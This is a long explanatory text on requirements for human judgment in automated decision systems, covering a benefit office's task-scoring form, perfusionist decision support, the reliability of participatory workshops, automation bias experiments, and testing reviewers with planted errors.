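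Suppose the benefit office rates tasks from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with higher scores favouring automation: how often the task occurs, how good the data are, how clear the rules are, and how easily the office can correct a mistake. It automates any task with a total score of 14 or more.

| Task | Frequency | Data | Rules | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculate a disputed overpayment | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 14 |
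| Decide whether a claimant concealed income | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 14 |

The two tasks get the same total, so the form recommends automating both. In the second, the rules score of 1 is the reason for reserving the decision, but the large number of cases offsets it, as can always happen when scores are added. The total also doesn't show how much depends on one person's opinion. Whoever gave a 4 for correction presumably reasoned that the office can repay a wrongly withheld benefit. The adviser who represents claimants might have given a 2, because the office cannot give back a flat that someone lost in the meantime. The task would then have scored 12.

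A gate would fix part of this. The office could require a person to decide whenever the rules score is 1 or 2, whatever the total. But the gate depends on someone entering an accurate score. A manager who has never handled an agency worker's claim might rate the rules at 4, because the form plainly says that claimants must declare income. The officers in the workshop know that the word "employer" causes trouble, but that knowledge can't be used until someone adds it to the form.

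A form also scores only the tasks someone has listed, and it treats each as a single unit. "Send a letter after a flag" would pass nearly any gate because it is frequent, cheap and follows a template. But that task includes a choice between phoning and writing, which no criterion covers.

Forms still have advantages. They are cheap, they make an office apply the same criteria to every task, and they leave a record that an auditor can challenge. An office can sensibly use them to sort tasks, then review those that fail a gate, those that score near the threshold and a random sample of the rest with the people who do them. It should keep each individual score, along with the scorer's name and reason, because a later reader can't work out from the total alone why a task was given to a machine.

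### From a remark to a requirement

Perfusionists run the machine that replaces a patient's heart and lungs during cardiac surgery. For *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, Seelam, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited eight unpaid perfusionists through professional networks and social media. Six gave interviews about their work, four commented on sketches of a system that would recommend actions, and five tried a more finished prototype. Some took part in more than one phase. Clinical experts on the research team, not an AI, wrote the recommendations by hand, using data from past operations.

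The perfusionists liked the idea of having what they called a second pair of eyes. They attributed many surgical errors to fatigue from hours of watching monitors and responding to alarms. They preferred to have recommendations explained with a decision tree rather than a table of probabilities or a description of what would have to change for another action to be right. In the final phase, five people attempted 15 tasks each and succeeded in 63 of the 75 attempts (84%). This shows that they could navigate the interface, but not whether they would notice a bad recommendation.

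In the second phase, a perfusionist said that the system would meet "a lot of resistance if it's something you have to do" and added, "I kinda like a timeout." Participants explained that they may not have time to respond to every suggestion.

The reserved judgment behind the remark is whether to change anything on the machine now, for example by raising the flow of blood. The perfusionist makes it while watching several monitors and listening to the surgeon, and the objection is to a system that requires their attention at a time they didn't choose. Seelam and colleagues conclude that future systems should preserve clinicians' control by "allowing perfusionists to acknowledge, question, reject, or review recommendations". That is a reasonable summary of the study, but as a requirement it has the same weakness as every clause that begins with "allow". It also fails to address the objection,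 because a system could offer all four options and still freeze the screen until the perfusionist picks one.

A drafter who kept the original remark in view might write a parent statement and three child clauses:

- The perfusionist shall decide whether to change a setting of the heart-lung machine in response to a recommendation.
- The system shall not change any setting of the machine.
- While it displays a recommendation, the system shall keep every reading visible and every control usable.
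- If the perfusionist does not respond to a recommendation within *T* seconds, the system shall remove it from the main screen and store it in the case record, marked "no response".

A tester can check the child clauses in a simulated operation by displaying 20 recommendations, ignoring them all, and trying each control. The test fails if a control stops working, a reading disappears, a setting changes, or the record lists an ignored recommendation as accepted.

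The last clause has two gaps that only perfusionists can fill. One is the value of *T*, which the team could estimate by timing perfusionists in simulated cases, including busy moments such as the start of bypass. The other is the meaning of "timeout". The drafter has taken it to mean that a recommendation should expire, but surgical teams also use "time-out" for the pause before the first incision, when everyone confirms the patient and the procedure. If the speaker meant something like that, the clause is wrong, and the system should save its less urgent recommendations for agreed pauses. The drafter can send both versions back and ask which is right.

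The study shows that this step matters even for single words. Participants could not tell what the "reject action" and "different action" buttons were for, so the researchers renamed the second one "alternative action". If the labels had not changed, a record of rejected recommendations would have mixed perfusionists who disagreed with the system with those who had pressed the wrong button.

The clauses also need to fit with the participants' other concerns. A tired perfusionist might miss a recommendation that disappears after *T* seconds, and some recommendations will be important. The specification therefore needs a separate clause for emergencies, in which the alarm continues until someone responds. When a recommendation may expire and when an alarm must continue is a clinical question, and the perfusionists told the researchers that practice differs between institutions. The hospital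 that uses the system should decide this with its own perfusionists and record who agreed to the decision.

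## How far workshop results can be trusted

Six of the eight people in the benefit office's workshop voted to let an officer choose whether to phone a claimant or write to her. Someone could cite that vote for any of three claims. The first is that officers now consider whether a claimant is likely to open a letter, which is a claim about current practice. The second is that a person should go on making this choice, which is a claim about what ought to happen. The third is that officers will keep choosing between phoning and writing if the screen offers both options, which is a claim about a design. A workshop can produce all three, but each needs a different kind of confirmation.

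### Three kinds of claim

Observation can confirm a claim about how the work is done. Somebody could sit with officers for two weeks, or compare the phone log with the case files to see whether officers call people who have previously ignored letters. A workshop is already fair evidence for this kind of claim, because the participants do the work.

Observing officers at work cannot confirm that a judgment ought to stay with people, because officers may do things they ought to stop doing. That claim requires legitimate representation, which means that the people affected by the choice, or others entitled to speak for them, take part and that someone with authority over the scheme adopts the result. Meeting these conditions does not invalidate good arguments against the result.

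The claim about the screen predicts behaviour, so it needs an experiment. The office could randomly give half its officers a screen with both options and the other half a screen that sends a letter unless the officer cancels it. It would then compare how often each group phones claimants who have not answered letters.

People often treat an accurate description of how experts work as proof that a design works. Suppose the workshop finds, and observation confirms, that experienced officers recognise some honest mistakes by looking at the original form. The supplier adds a scan of the form to the review screen and advertises that experts have confirmed that its system preserves officers' judgment. But the experts confirmed only that they use the form today, not that an officer with 70 claims a day will scroll down to the scan. The office could test this by planting files with a telling change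 of handwriting and counting how many officers notice it with and without the new screen.

For *Co-Producing AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) held four three-hour workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and civil-society advocates. From these and a literature review, they designed a process in which citizens share decisions about an AI system, from defining the problem to maintaining the product. They acknowledge that the workshops gave the process only "preliminary face validity", meaning that it looked sensible to the people present, and did not establish that it reduces harm. Yet in their conclusion they write that the review and workshops "demonstrated concrete mechanisms" for moving decisions towards the affected public, and also that the process remains conceptual until someone validates it. A policy document could easily quote the first statement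 and leave out the second.

Participants' approval of a design is also weak evidence that it works. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in the UK help build AI agents to answer questions about home energy use on their behalf. A language model wrote a description of each person from a survey, and the person corrected and tested it in an interview. Most came to feel that their agent represented them well. Fell then put five energy scenarios to the people and the agents separately. Their answers only partly matched, and the agents' were more decisive, more abstract and more alike than the people's. Fell argues that taking part can create trust and hide the mismatch. The study had no comparison group with ready-made agents, so it can't show how much of the trust came from taking part.

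### Small groups that choose themselves

*When no one shows up (at first)* (Munarini, 2025) describes a workshop on fairness in automated hiring for young people who were not AI experts. Ten people registered, but only one was there at the start. Three more arrived over the next forty minutes, two of whom had not registered. Nobody was paid, and the organiser could not send reminders because the registration form did not ask for contact details, to protect privacy. She replaced the planned group exercises with one conversation. She thought the four participants spoke at greater length and more openly than a larger group would have, and that a workshop's value does not grow in proportion to attendance.

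That is a good reply if the aim is to discover considerations, because one person is enough to report that a form confuses agency workers. It doesn't help in estimating how common the confusion is. Small groups also miss problems. If one officer in five knows about a problem, a random group of four has a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of including none of them. The chance falls to 17% with eight officers and 7% with twelve.

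These figures assume random selection, but volunteers are not a random group. If the officers who work with interpreters are too busy to attend, the subject of interpreters may never come up, however many volunteers are added. Organisers can make this worse by inviting people they know. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, examined 37 AI projects that involved outside participants and found that researchers usually did the recruiting and left many details undocumented. For their own study, they approached ten researchers they already knew of, interviewed five, and acknowledged that their personal networks had biased the selection.

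Organisers can reduce the problem by approaching people who would not volunteer, paying them, and adding sessions until new participants stop raising new points. They can also report who refused. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports this for 80 interviews. About 63% of the patients and caregivers contacted agreed to take part, but only 41% of the clinicians and developers did. Those who declined cited a lack of time, interest or expertise, so busy clinicians were probably underrepresented.

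### Rank and group pressure

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. When everyone else in the room followed Asch's instructions to give the same wrong answer, participants went along with it about a third of the time. The right answer was obvious, and the others had no power over the participant. A new officer who disagrees with a senior colleague about a claimant's honesty has less clear evidence and risks more by speaking up.

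Workshop reports rarely let a reader judge how much differences in power between participants affected the results. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rambach, Gleim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies in which clinical staff contributed to the design of such systems, and most gave little information about these differences. One exception held separate sessions for physicians and nurses to reduce the effect of hierarchy, but the review does not report whether nurses spoke differently as a result.

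In separate sessions, physicians do not hear the nurses' objections and cannot answer them. An organiser can let the groups meet apart first, then bring them together to discuss both sets of written answers. Recording each person's answer before and after the discussion, with the reason for any change, also helps. A junior officer who can give no reason for changing her vote may simply have given in, whereas one who changed it because a colleague pointed out a document she had missed has learned something.

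### Systems that participants have not used

Workshops often ask people about a system that does not exist yet, and the technology may have changed by the time a designer reads the answers. Rai and colleagues held interviews between January and August 2023 about tools that infer a person's mental state from phones and wearable devices, and published the results in December 2025. One developer had said that the groups of patients used to develop such tools were too small for diagnosis, which may no longer be true.

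Some participants will also know much more than others about the topic. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* by asking each of 22 health professionals where their views came from. The researchers noted whether each person had used AI tools, had used only conventional decision-support software, or was imagining a future system. A reader can give more weight to the first group on how AI behaves, and similar weight to all three groups on how a ward works.

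Participants' remarks about their work tend to stay valid longer than their remarks about the software. "The software cannot recognise mixed emotions" may be out of date after one update, but "I need to hear the patient's own account" should still hold after several. Organisers can also ask participants to assume that the AI has already improved. The survey *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging* asked 146 parents and carers about a case in which AI was better at reading scans, and 66% would still prefer a doctor or nurse to check them. A more accurate model would not make that answer obsolete, though the respondents might change their minds after using one.

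### Experts with a role to protect

Health studies published in 2025 and 2026 repeatedly report that AI should support clinical judgment, not replace it. Ten of the 37 studies that Rambach and colleagues reviewed state this aim explicitly. Abu Assab and colleagues heard the same view in Jordan, and *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports it from acute-care clinicians. Some of those clinicians also feared that relying on AI would erode their skills.

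A hospital should take this agreement seriously, if only because a system the staff reject will probably fail. But the agreement is poor evidence that clinicians judge better than AI, because people could reach it for different reasons. One clinician may have seen software miss an obvious infection, while another may expect to be blamed for its mistakes or worry about her job.

Patients and caregivers have no clinical job to protect, and most of them say something similar. Among the 146 parents and carers, 73% thought that AI should only check human judgment and not act on its own, although 64% expected it to replace doctors and nurses in reading bone X-rays one day. In *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, a 71-year-old patient accepted AI decisions about his treatment "together with the doctor", but not by AI alone. In *Patient expectations for artificial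 intelligence transparency and agency*, 21 members of patient and family advisory councils rated AI making treatment decisions autonomously at 1.38 on a scale from 1 to 5. That group was 95% white and 81% had a degree, so it was not representative of patients in general.

Professional self-interest therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The patients' answers are not conclusive either, since patients may prefer the arrangement they know or repeat what their doctors have told them. The finding is also less uniform than it appears in the summaries. In the study by Rai and colleagues, only 12 of 80 people raised the point as a condition of trust: five of 20 clinicians, five of 20 caregivers, two of 20 developers and none of 20 adolescents. But the article quotes two young patients making a similar point, so the counts are rough, and people who did not mention it may still agree with it.

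People who agree that AI should "support" clinical judgment can also disagree about who should check whom. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 71% of respondents wanted the doctor to be responsible for decisions involving AI, but 48% also wanted AI to check doctors' judgment, and 20% opposed this. An emergency physician in the acute-care study said AI would ideally reinforce what the physician already thought or prompt a new way of thinking. To check doctors' judgment as those patients wanted, a system would have to compare its reading with the doctor's and report any difference. The physician might be satisfied with a system that offers suggestions on request. Both systems "support" clinical judgment, so a drafter who has only that word does not know which to specify.

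Favourable attitudes also do not show that the support works. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* reports that 82% of the 650 families who completed a questionnaire were positive about AI as a tool to support clinicians. It also compares emergency cases with and without AI output. Physicians asked a senior colleague for advice in 12.5% of cases with AI and 14.3% without, a difference that was not significant, and their average confidence was identical. These were secondary measures, so they do not settle whether the tool was worth having, but no one could have predicted these results from the families' approval.

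The best way to address the suspicion that experts are acting out of self-interest is to test their own work alongside the machine's. In American lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents, which lawyers traditionally found by reading everything. *An Uncommon Task* (Delgado, Barocas and Levy, 2022) describes exercises hosted from 2006 to 2011 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which lawyers and computer scientists simulated this search together using real retrieval software. Lawyers had reason to resist automation, but they largely set the goals of the evaluation, and the attempt to automate their work led people to examine how well manual review performed. Lawyers first used machine learning for this task in an actual case in 2012. This is one unusually successful example, but it shows that experts with a stake in the result can help produce evidence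 against their own methods.

### People who are not in the room

Participants in Mushkani and colleagues' workshops argued that power over AI should move towards the communities that live with its effects, but no lay citizens took part. In the clinical studies, too, participants were mostly the intended users. Rambach and colleagues list physicians in 27 of the 37 studies, nurses in 16 and therapists in five. They warn that a system built without nurses may leave out what nurses notice at the bedside, such as small changes in behaviour that never reach a structured record.

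Other people can only partly speak for a group that is absent from a workshop, though organisers often suggest this. In the study by Rai and colleagues, seven of the 20 adolescents said they would trust an output that matched their own beliefs or experience, compared with one of the 20 caregivers. In the imaging survey, parents and carers also preferred a human check more strongly than young people did, with an average of 3.89 out of 5 against 3.51. A design team that had asked only parents and carers would have overestimated how much young people wanted a human check.

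Sometimes an organiser can only get a substitute for a group's own participation. A newborn baby cannot speak, and a claimant suspected of fraud may not speak freely to the office that pays her. The office could ask an independent advice centre to hold a session with current claimants and pass on their comments anonymously. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes that projects at least record when an expert or intermediary spoke on behalf of a group, so that nobody later mistakes this for the group's own participation.

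### How much participants could decide

Even a well-chosen group has little influence if the organisers have already made the important decisions. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 papers that reported participatory methods in AI design and interviewed 12 of their authors. They placed the projects on a scale with four modes. A project may consult people about their preferences, include them in discussing options, collaborate with them on designs, or let them own the process, which means they also decide how it runs. Most of the projects only consulted people about their preferences.

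| What participants did or could do | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Help to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Give input on the model, such as its features or decision threshold | 8 |
| Rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Take part throughout the system's life | 3 |

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, and all 80 let participants influence the user interface. In the benefit office, that would mean asking officers where to put the claimant's explanation on the screen but not asking anyone whether the threshold for suspicion should be 0.6 or 0.8.

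The zero in the table needs careful interpretation because all these projects began as AI projects, and one whose participants had rejected AI would probably not have produced a paper about designing it. The review also covers work only up to 2023. Some of the researchers interviewed defended limited participation, and one argued that two hours were better than nothing. That is reasonable as long as the project does not describe the two hours as shared control.

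Rambach and colleagues' review, published in October 2026, covers clinical systems only. They searched four databases for studies published from 2012 to February 2026, screened 4,318 records after removing duplicates, read 64 studies in full and kept 37. Only eight used terms such as "co-design" or "participatory design". Clinicians mostly helped to define requirements, fit systems into their workflows and design explanations. In six studies they helped to choose variables for training the model, but developers generally made the decisions about the model itself. When a study didn't mention something, the reviewers recorded it as unreported, since the team may have done more than it wrote down. As a result, they could not assess how the projects distributed power.

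Participants can also lose influence after the workshop, when someone turns their ideas into a system. *Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) describes two workshops, with eight and six members of the public, who built models of imagined AI agents from materials such as Lego, Play-Doh and scrap paper. They made 14 models, each with a story about the agent's effects on a community. In a third workshop, 43 people from government, industry, research and charities judged whether the agents were feasible, what they would need, and when between 2025 and 2035 they might arrive.

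Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more views but meant that the people who made the models were absent when experts assessed them. Schneiders and colleagues think the makers might have benefited from that discussion. The experts might have benefited too. For example, if someone models an agent that reads letters aloud to her grandmother, an engineer may dismiss it because such a product already exists. The maker could explain that her grandmother distrusts official letters and wants to know who is really writing. Schneiders and colleagues recommend keeping the same participants throughout and pairing each idea with feasibility studies, prototypes and rounds of feedback. They have not yet tested this, and it would take more money and patience than a one-afternoon workshop.

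### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means involving people in a project to make it look legitimate without giving them real influence over it. *The Right to AI* (2025) mentions two signs, a lack of real decision-making power and a lack of follow-through. *ONION* (2025) summarises an account by Mona Sloane and colleagues, who warned of organisations that use participation superficially to satisfy the law or improve their public relations. They also distinguished three kinds of participation: work, such as labelling data; consultation; and justice, which addresses imbalances of power. A project can honestly do any of these, but it becomes participation-washing if, for example, the organisers present consultation as shared power.

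In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, writing about city planning, arranged citizen participation on a ladder of eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She argued that participation is a matter of how much power people have, so an organiser cannot demonstrate it by counting who attended. *The urban right to AI* (2026) applies the ladder to AI and places many surveys and one-off consultations on the middle rungs, where people can comment but cannot decide.

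Three questions help to detect participation-washing. One is whether participants could have stopped the project. Munarini's workshop included a "Question Zero", which asks whether a task needs AI at all, but participants can discuss this without having the power to act on the answer. Often nobody in the room can have that power, because a legislature has ordered the system or a minister has signed the contract. In that case, before people agree to come, the organisers should tell them which decisions they can change, and if there are none, the event is a briefing.

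How far the results can be trusted also depends on whether participants saw the final text. A draft may change a great deal after the meeting, as when a lawyer replaces "the officer shall decide" with "the officer may comment". Asking participants to comment on a draft, as the AutoPractices team did, is a good start. Organisers should also send them the text after the last substantial edit and publish any objections they did not accept.

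The last test is whether someone can trace each requirement to what participants said. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* defines participation as documented influence that can be linked to changes in a system or its governance. But an organiser can pass this test by choosing remarks that suit a decision already made. Suppose a specification has 12 clauses, each with a supporting quotation, but all 12 were in the supplier's draft before the workshop. The quotations then don't show that participants influenced the specification. An auditor should compare the drafts from before and after the workshop, and also trace each remark to the clause it produced or the reason it produced none.

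### What a workshop report must disclose

Someone who was not at a workshop can rely on its results only if the report contains enough to judge them. It should disclose:

- who organised and paid for the workshop, and what they stood to gain from the result;
- how the organisers found participants, how many they invited, how many refused or stayed away, and what they paid those who came;
- each participant's role, seniority and interest in the outcome, at a level of detail that does not identify them;
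- which affected groups were absent, and who spoke for them;
- what participants had in front of them, including the version and date of any AI system, and whether they had used it;
- which decisions were open to them, and which the organisers had already made;
- their answers before and after discussion, with the reasons of those who disagreed;
- who wrote the requirements, what changed after the meeting, and whether participants approved the final text;
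- for each result, whether it describes current work, says what ought to happen or predicts what a design will do, and what evidence beyond the workshop supports it.

Most of this is easy to record at the time. The entry for the vote on phoning claimants could be short: "We invited 30 officers from four towns. Nine volunteered and we chose four. The other participants were an appeals specialist, a claimants' adviser, a former claimant and an engineer from the supplier. No current claimant took part. The group worked from paper files and had not seen the new system. Before the discussion, five of the eight wanted an officer to choose between phoning and writing. Afterwards, six did. The other two preferred a standard letter because it treats everyone alike. Seven approved the final clause. We have not tested whether the new screen leads officers to phone."

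## Whether people exercise the judgment left to them

Two officers at the benefit office each record a finding of deliberate concealment. One read the claimant's explanation, compared it with the form and the payroll entries, and found it hard to believe. The other looked at the score, clicked on four documents so the record would list them, and pasted in the paragraph of reasons she uses most days. Both records contain a name, a finding, written reasons and a list of documents, so both satisfy the specification.

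The officer who pasted her reasons exercised judgment in name only. The design reserves the question for her and her name is on the answer, but the answer came from the system. A person exercises judgment when her finding depends on what she has read and weighed. If the claimant had explained that the agency had promised to declare her wages for her, the careful officer might have reached a different finding, but her colleague would have pasted the same paragraph. Nobody can see this difference in a single record, but an office can look for it by changing the facts in the files and checking whether the findings change.

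*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) similarly argues that, under EU law, a person who rubber-stamps automated outputs provides no meaningful oversight, even if nothing happens without her approval. Ben Green has argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms often work this way in practice.

*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on a week-long seminar in the summer of 2025 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre, where specialists in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed what makes oversight effective. It lists four conditions. The person needs epistemic access (she can find out what matters about the situation), causal power to change the outcome, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A specification can do much to secure access and power by putting the right documents on the screen and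 letting the officer cancel a penalty. It has much less influence over whether a tired officer keeps reading, or whether she cares more about helping the claimant or clearing the queue. The four conditions come from argument and discussion among experts, not from an experiment, and the report recommends testing each oversight design and revising it.

### Why people adopt the system's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what the system fails to flag. An officer who penalises a man only because the system flagged him makes an error of commission. If the system gives no warning that the payroll entries belong to his father, and she overlooks this as a result, she makes an error of omission. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified one cause in 1983. Automation takes over the work and leaves people to monitor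 it, which they do badly. Expertise gives limited protection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

Anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from a given answer, can produce the same result even when the answer comes from a colleague. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. An officer has much better reason to pay attention to a score of 0.83 than to a wheel, so the score is probably harder to set aside.

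Workload makes checking less likely. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh asked people to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants missed many of the system's failures, but did much better when watching it was their only task. An officer with 1.7 minutes for each claim also has to divide her attention between checking the system and clearing the queue.

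People are also more likely to miss things that seldom occur. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered pictures for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, because an AI system's mistakes become harder to catch as the system improves and makes fewer of them.

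Finally, people may agree with an AI because it is easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) argues that organisations add to the incentive to agree. An officer who defers to the system may be acting rationally if her office is short of time, sets productivity targets and has managers who approve of the system's outputs. Training her to resist bias won't change those incentives.

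### Experiments with biased advice

Researchers can measure how far people follow a system they have good reason to question. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 and presented in 2024. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They spent five minutes adding up numbers, and decided how much of a sum invested in them to give back. The researchers trained AI models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other characteristics, and the "fair" models left those two out.

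Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some saw grades from a fair model, and others saw grades from a generic model. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told those who saw the generic model's grades that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Among those who used the fair models, the preference for women disappeared but the nationality bias remained. The generic models strongly favoured men, and professionals who used them discriminated against women and Italians. The warning made no visible difference, since people were as likely to follow a generic model as a fair one.

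But the professionals did not follow either type very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Still, a small influence on each choice was enough to reverse the direction of the gender discrimination, so advice can do harm even when people do not follow it blindly.

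The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals and held workshops with them. Participants saw themselves as representing their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. In Dagstuhl's terms, they may have lacked fitting intentions. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on how decisions turned out. The experiment's main limitation is that the professionals saw only a table of six characteristics for each applicant. Without letters to read or anyone to phone, they had little basis for the kind of individual judgment the benefit office wants.

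A University of Washington team ran a comparable experiment with résumés. *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, an article in the trade magazine HRD, reports that participants chose three of five candidates to interview in each of four trials. Four of the candidates had equal credentials, and details such as their names signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first trial, and in the others they saw neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions from a simulated AI. Norton (2026) reports the main result in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

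Because the qualified candidates were equal, no single résumé contained a reason to reject the AI's suggestion, and the discrimination appeared only across many choices. An officer who judges one claim at a time could not detect a pattern like this, however carefully she read. The benefit office therefore needs both real-time oversight of single outputs and systemic oversight, in which somebody studies results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, separates the two for this reason.

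A third experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), found much less automation bias. Members of the US Military Academy at West Point and of the general public made an identification, received advice that sometimes contradicted it, and could then change their answer. The researchers counted it as automation bias when someone switched to a wrong answer because the AI recommended it, which happened at a rate no higher than 9.0% in either group. This rate covers only errors of commission, and everyone had already answered before seeing the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to switch.

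These experiments don't yield a general rate of automation bias that a designer could put in a specification, because the results depend on what people know, what they have to lose, and when they see the advice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures of success. Such studies show that deference can happen and what affects it, but an office has to measure how often its own officers defer.

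### Whether review improves the result

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while people and AI tended to gain from creating content together. When people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI outperformed people, adding a person tended to reduce performance.

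The AI systems in those experiments are now old, but the comparison has become more important as systems have improved. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three standards for oversight. Handover requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection requires her to recognise bad outputs and override them. Synergy requires the person and the system together to outperform either alone, which the meta-analysis shows they often fail to do. An office that reserves the question of intent for its officers because claimants are owed individual consideration does not need synergy. But if it tells the public that human review makes its decisions more accurate, it is claiming at least that the officers correct more mistakes than they introduce.

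A more accurate system can also make its reviewers less careful. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters AI recommendations of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on the résumés and were more likely to select the recommended candidate automatically. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters. When a supplier improves a system, the office using it should therefore test its officers again, because their review may have got worse.

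The form of the advice also matters. Spatola (2024), in *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, compared chatbots that gave people instructions, answers, or both. In his 2026 article, he reports that formats designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, were associated with greater reliance over time. When the chatbot later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to notice even obvious errors. This is another reason not to let the system draft an officer's findings. Drafts would speed up the first month's work, but officers might have stopped noticing errors in them by the end of it.

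Figures about automation bias are easy to misread. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, not 45.5% of all their diagnoses. Suppose AI help reduced a clinician's errors from 20 to 11, and five of the 11 came from following bad advice. The share would be 45.5%, but patients would still be better off with the AI.

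The opposite mistake is to look only at the average. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* warns that an average gain can hide rare but severe failures. If a hospital's doctors made 11 errors instead of 20, but five of the 11 were new, the hospital would want to know whether those five were minor or fatal.

### Checklists and empirical tests

An auditor can check whether human oversight works by inspecting the arrangements for it or by testing the overseers. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe these as the two ends of a range. A checklist might cover whether the overseer knows that people tend to trust AI too much, has had training, and has a stop button. Checklists are cheap, and every office can use the same one. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system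 for a set time while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

A checklist cannot show that anyone would press the button. It is also hard to finish, because someone can always add another item, such as a limit on shift length or the skills an overseer must have. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had already built.

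Tests also have limits. They require money and people with research training, which a small company may not have. A result from one hospital may not apply to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat a test after an update or a change of staff. Answers about fairness are also hard to score because people disagree about what is fair. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that there is no ground truth for "safe enough", so somebody has to choose the pass mark.

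Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, using a test when a checklist does not give a clear enough answer. That is sensible, but for a reserved judgment a designer might require a test even when the checklist clearly shows that people can exercise it. If officers cannot cancel a penalty, the design fails and no experiment is needed, but if they can, the auditor still does not know whether they would. Standards bodies in Europe have begun drafting a clause on testing for automation bias, and The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues that the law should make such tests compulsory. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also acknowledges cases in which oversight succeeded, such as child welfare experts in the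 UK who corrected erroneous algorithmic advice.

### Testing with planted errors

A tester can plant errors in ordinary work and count how many the officers find. There is no known correct answer on intent to check officers against, so the planted errors should be ones that a careful reader would recognise. For example, the payroll entries might show a different date of birth from the form, or the system's summary might mention a letter that is not in the file. An officer who catches the error has shown that she read the evidence. She may still judge intent poorly, but an officer who missed the error had probably not read the evidence closely enough to judge it well.

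An officer scores a hit when she rejects a planted error and raises a false alarm when she rejects an output that the tester knows to be correct. The test needs correct outputs as well as faulty ones, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every error.

Suppose the contract requires officers to catch at least 80% of errors, and they catch 45 of 50 planted ones. That is 90%, but they might catch a different share of another 50. The 95% confidence interval, calculated with the common Wilson method, runs from about 79% to 96%. Since it includes rates below 80%, the test does not show that officers meet the requirement. If they had caught 46, the lower end would be 81%. If they had caught 90 of 100, the interval would be 83% to 94%, so the same 90% rate would pass with a larger test.

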